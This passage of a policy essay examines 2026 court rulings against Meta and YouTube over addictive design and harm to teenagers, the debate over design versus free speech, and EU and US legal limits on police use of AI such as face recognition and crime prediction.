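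Responsibility could also fall on those who knew of a danger or should have known. A detective who has read that a match is not an identification can foresee a wrongful arrest. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a New Mexico ruling against Meta, describes what the company knew. An internal report from 2018 treated autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". A 2019 document reported that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who seek out children for sexual abuse, belonged to teenagers.

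Courts consider what a reasonable company would have expected as well as what the company actually knew. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal risk by never studying its users. The New Mexico judge took this approach to Meta's chatbots, finding harmful use by teenagers "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury awarded her $6 million and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent, or $4.2 million. Half of the total was punitive damages, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive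 damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026).

The sum is tiny for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

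In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to tell young people about risks, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial in the same case without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

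The New Mexico order puts Meta's $567 million in a fund for repairing the harm, although PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes it as a fine. About three-quarters, $420 million, is for treatment, and the rest pays for prevention, screening and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. Judge Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies had contributed to the harm. Meta has said it will appeal.

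Meta took in about $700 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $567 million is less than a day's revenue. But New Mexico has only about 2 million people. If every state won as much per resident, the total would be roughly $90 billion.

Meta's lawyers argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the existing damage, but not to close. Biedscheid agreed and based the ruling on this comparison, treating the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as the pollution.

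Meta also made several versions of the many-hands argument:

- **Other companies contributed.** The First Judicial District Court accepted this, and noted that criminals mostly use Snapchat to blackmail children with sexual images. But under New Mexico law a cause can act in combination with others, so their part reduced Meta's bill without excusing it.
- **Many New Mexico teenagers already faced poverty, violence or neglect.** Biedscheid replied that a wrongdoer is responsible for the harm done even if the victim was unusually vulnerable.
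- **The police lacked the staff to investigate.** An investigator testified that police need a warrant to open about 75 per cent of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in the state, because nobody at Meta has reviewed them. Biedscheid ruled that Meta could not hand the consequences of its platforms to the police and then blame them for failing.

The ruling bases liability mainly on contribution and knowledge, and uses Meta's market share to divide the cost. Market share is a rough measure of contribution, because an app's share of the harm can be much larger than its share of the viewing. According to a survey in evidence, 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 per cent TikTok and 50 per cent Instagram, yet school staff testified that Instagram caused them the most trouble.

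### Whether social media caused the harm

Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 21 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

Such estimates compare depression rates among heavy users and other students. If 30 in every 100 heavy users are depressed, compared with 20 in every 100 other students, social media might explain 10 of the 30 cases. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have had the same rate of depression. Ward adjusted for the other factors recorded in the survey, but loneliness may lead students to spend more time online, and a survey taken at one time can't fully separate this from any effect social media has on them.

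Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including clinicians' experience, Meta's documents, and experiments in which people who used social media less became less lonely and depressed. That is a reasonable way to decide a civil case, which doesn't require scientific certainty. But Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much harm came from Meta, or how much would disappear if Meta changed a particular feature.

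A figure for a whole population is also weak evidence about one person. If social media caused the condition of 21 per cent of affected students, the chance that it caused any one student's condition is about one in five, if nothing else is known about that student. The woman in Los Angeles needed evidence about her own life, while a state that sues over the health of its young people doesn't have to identify which of them were harmed.

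### Free speech and the design of feeds

American platforms have two main legal defences. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects them from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects their own speech. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it chose to sue Meta over how the company designed its products rather than as a publisher. The lawyers in Los Angeles also focused on design.

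Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that design can't be separated from content. He imagines an Instagram with the same endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He says nobody would get addicted to it, and concludes that the content causes the harm. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

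The paint example shows that design does no harm without content, but content might still do less harm without the design, since an effect can need both. Masnick's worry about the theory's consequences is more serious. Every forum and search engine has to put its users' material in some order, and if any order can be a defective design, small sites could face lawsuits they can't afford to fight.

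California's SB 976 forbids platforms to give minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused, because he thought their free-speech challenge was unlikely to succeed. In *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Davila accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value, but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The software picks a video for someone because it predicts that she will watch it, not because the platform's managers endorse it. The decision was preliminary, so the companies could still win.

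A feed only partly reflects what its users want. X counts a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, and the company, not the viewer, chose that weighting. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that readers said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. As a feed reflects more of the company's choices, the company becomes more responsible for it but also has a stronger claim that the feed is its own speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

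The day after Davila's decision, Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, partly because he thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

| Feature for New Mexico users under 18 | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from connected users |
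| Like counts | Off unless a parent agrees |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | No more than 90 hours a month in total |
| Recommending their accounts to adults | Forbidden unless the two are already connected |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| What the ranking algorithm aims for | No change |

The time limit amounts to about three hours a day. It would affect the heaviest 1 per cent of the state's teenage Facebook users, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook, but not a teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the two apps.

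Biedscheid agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to addictive use. He left them in place partly because the whole industry uses them and only Meta was before him. The problem of many hands therefore complicated the remedy as well as the question of blame. It also complicated age checks, on which most of the protections depend. Federal privacy law restricts what Meta can collect from children under 13, and the court had no power over the phone companies and app stores that might know a user's age. The state's attorney general called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do, according to KANW (2026).

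Laws that cover every platform avoid some of these difficulties. Moon (2026) reports in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* that the European Commission said in July 2026 that the two platforms' addictive designs violate the EU's Digital Services Act. Such a finding may not be final, because the Commission first issues preliminary findings, which a company can contest, and can impose a fine only after a formal decision. Australia's planned opt-out would apply to all the large platforms but leave the choice to each user, so it would give people some control without making any company responsible for its default feed.

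### Legal limits on police AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Because of the word "solely", the ban might not cover a risk score that an analyst adjusts using other intelligence, as staff did with Chicago's list. Under the Commission's guidelines, forecasts about places also generally fall outside the ban, so the act would probably allow software like PredPol's.

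The act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They can use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing this. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The act does not apply in London, where the Metropolitan Police scan millions of faces a year.

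Searching stored photographs, as police did in Williams's case, remains legal in the EU as a "high-risk" use. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to the offence. They also may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone. This resembles Detroit's requirement for independent evidence, but a weak line-up might satisfy the EU rule unless courts require the other evidence to be independent.

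The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those that cover police tools until as late as December 2027, but left the two bans in place.

In the United States, some of the strictest rules are local. More than 20 cities and counties have laws that require elected officials to approve police surveillance technology. Under Oakland's 2018 law, which is typical, police must publish a policy for each new tool and an assessment of its effects. An advisory commission reviews both documents, and the city council votes before police can buy or use the tool. New York's 2020 law requires the police to disclose their tools but does not let the council reject them.

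These laws give control to people residents can vote out, and they make it harder for officials to claim later that they could not have foreseen a problem. They are also easy to weaken. In 2024, San Francisco's voters let police start using a new tool and submit a policy for it up to a year later. In Denver, cameras kept running after the council voted against them, and in New Orleans, a private network offered what the council had restricted.

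### Four places to make a change

People who want to reduce a harm can change the model, the interface, the institution or the decision to use the system at all.

| What changes | On a platform | In a police force |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How the ranking weighs predicted responses | How a forecast counts crimes that patrols discovered |
| Interface | Notifications and like counts | What a detective sees alongside a match |
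| Institution | Who reviews reports of abuse | What evidence an arrest requires |
| Decision to deploy | Whether children get personalised feeds | Whether police search faces at all |

Changes to the model are the easiest to test, because researchers can assign them to people at random. Moving hostile posts down X feeds for a week made users feel about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party, but it did not change the posts or the reasons for writing them. For police forecasts, researchers have tested the correction for patrol records only in simulations, and it would not change how officers treat the people they meet.

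In a two-week experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) had 237 smartphone users receive their notifications as usual, every hour, in three batches a day or not at all. People with three batches reported better moods and more control over their phones than those with the usual notifications. Those with none gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. This gives some support to the New Mexico order, which limits notifications at certain hours but still lets friends' messages through. However, the experiment did not change what people saw when they opened an app, and the results may not apply to teenagers.

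The best evidence for changing an institution comes from New York, where in 2013 the police department began requiring officers to explain in writing, in more detail, why they had stopped someone. Jonathan Mummolo (2018) found that the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately. Officers told him that they expected closer scrutiny and became more cautious. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard to explain a sudden jump by slower trends. The rule did not change where commanders sent officers, so people in heavily patrolled areas were still more likely to be stopped. A similar rule might help with stops that begin with an algorithm's flag, since the deputy who stopped Alek Schott in Texas usually recorded only "prior knowledge" as the reason.

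San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches, none of which produced a match. The ban seems to have made such searches rare, but it did not end them because outside agencies still had the technology. A ban also gives up any benefits the tool has, which the narrower changes try to keep.

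What to change depends on where the fault is. Jason Vernau was arrested in Miami after a bank sent police the wrong clip. A more accurate model would not have prevented the arrest, but a rule requiring detectives to check time stamps probably would have.

### Is the advice too vague?

Critics can fairly complain that "consider the whole system" does not tell an engineer or a legislator what to do. Chen and Metcalf concede part of this in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society. They say that policymakers and companies often leave "sociotechnical" undefined, and that some technologists have arguably used the word to disclaim responsibility for difficult social questions. They want a sociotechnical approach to instead make developers, the organisations that use their products, and regulators all answerable for what happens after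 a system goes into use.

They answer the complaint by asking three questions about any proposed system: what surrounds the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved.

Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital, illustrates the question about a system's surroundings. It warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had concentrated on doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the program and explaining its output, so they needed training too.

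Chen and Metcalf illustrate the question about what a technology can solve with an app that American law has required for publicly funded home carers since 2016. The app tracks where carers are and makes them log their tasks, to prevent fraud and wasted time. But much of their work does not divide into tasks, and carers found the app disruptive and felt spied on. Officials might have redesigned the app or dropped the idea if they had asked carers first.

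These questions help find omissions but don't settle what to do about them. Two officials could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether a tool's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Chen and Metcalf present the questions as a starting point, not a complete set of policies.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, offers more detailed advice. He and colleagues had earlier collected 173 items from 17 papers on socio-technical design and related fields, and checked them against 306 problems recorded in 13 cases, including hospitals and factories. This produced eight rules of thumb. One is that people should be able to see how work is progressing and get feedback on it. For AI, Herrmann adds that colleagues, as well as the software, should help explain its output. The check suggests that the rules cover the kinds of problem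 that occur, but it doesn't show that designers who follow them build better systems. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI.

Courts can also reject vague proposals. In New Mexico, a computer scientist testified that Meta could make its algorithm pursue educational goals, ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over longer periods. Judge Biedscheid rejected the state's requests for changes to the algorithm as "vague and aspirational", and refused to appoint a child safety monitor for similar reasons. But he did forbid Meta to recommend children's accounts to adults they don't know, which also restricts the algorithm. Meta can check its compliance with that rule by counting such recommendations, whereas nobody had specified how much educational value a feed must have or how to measure it.
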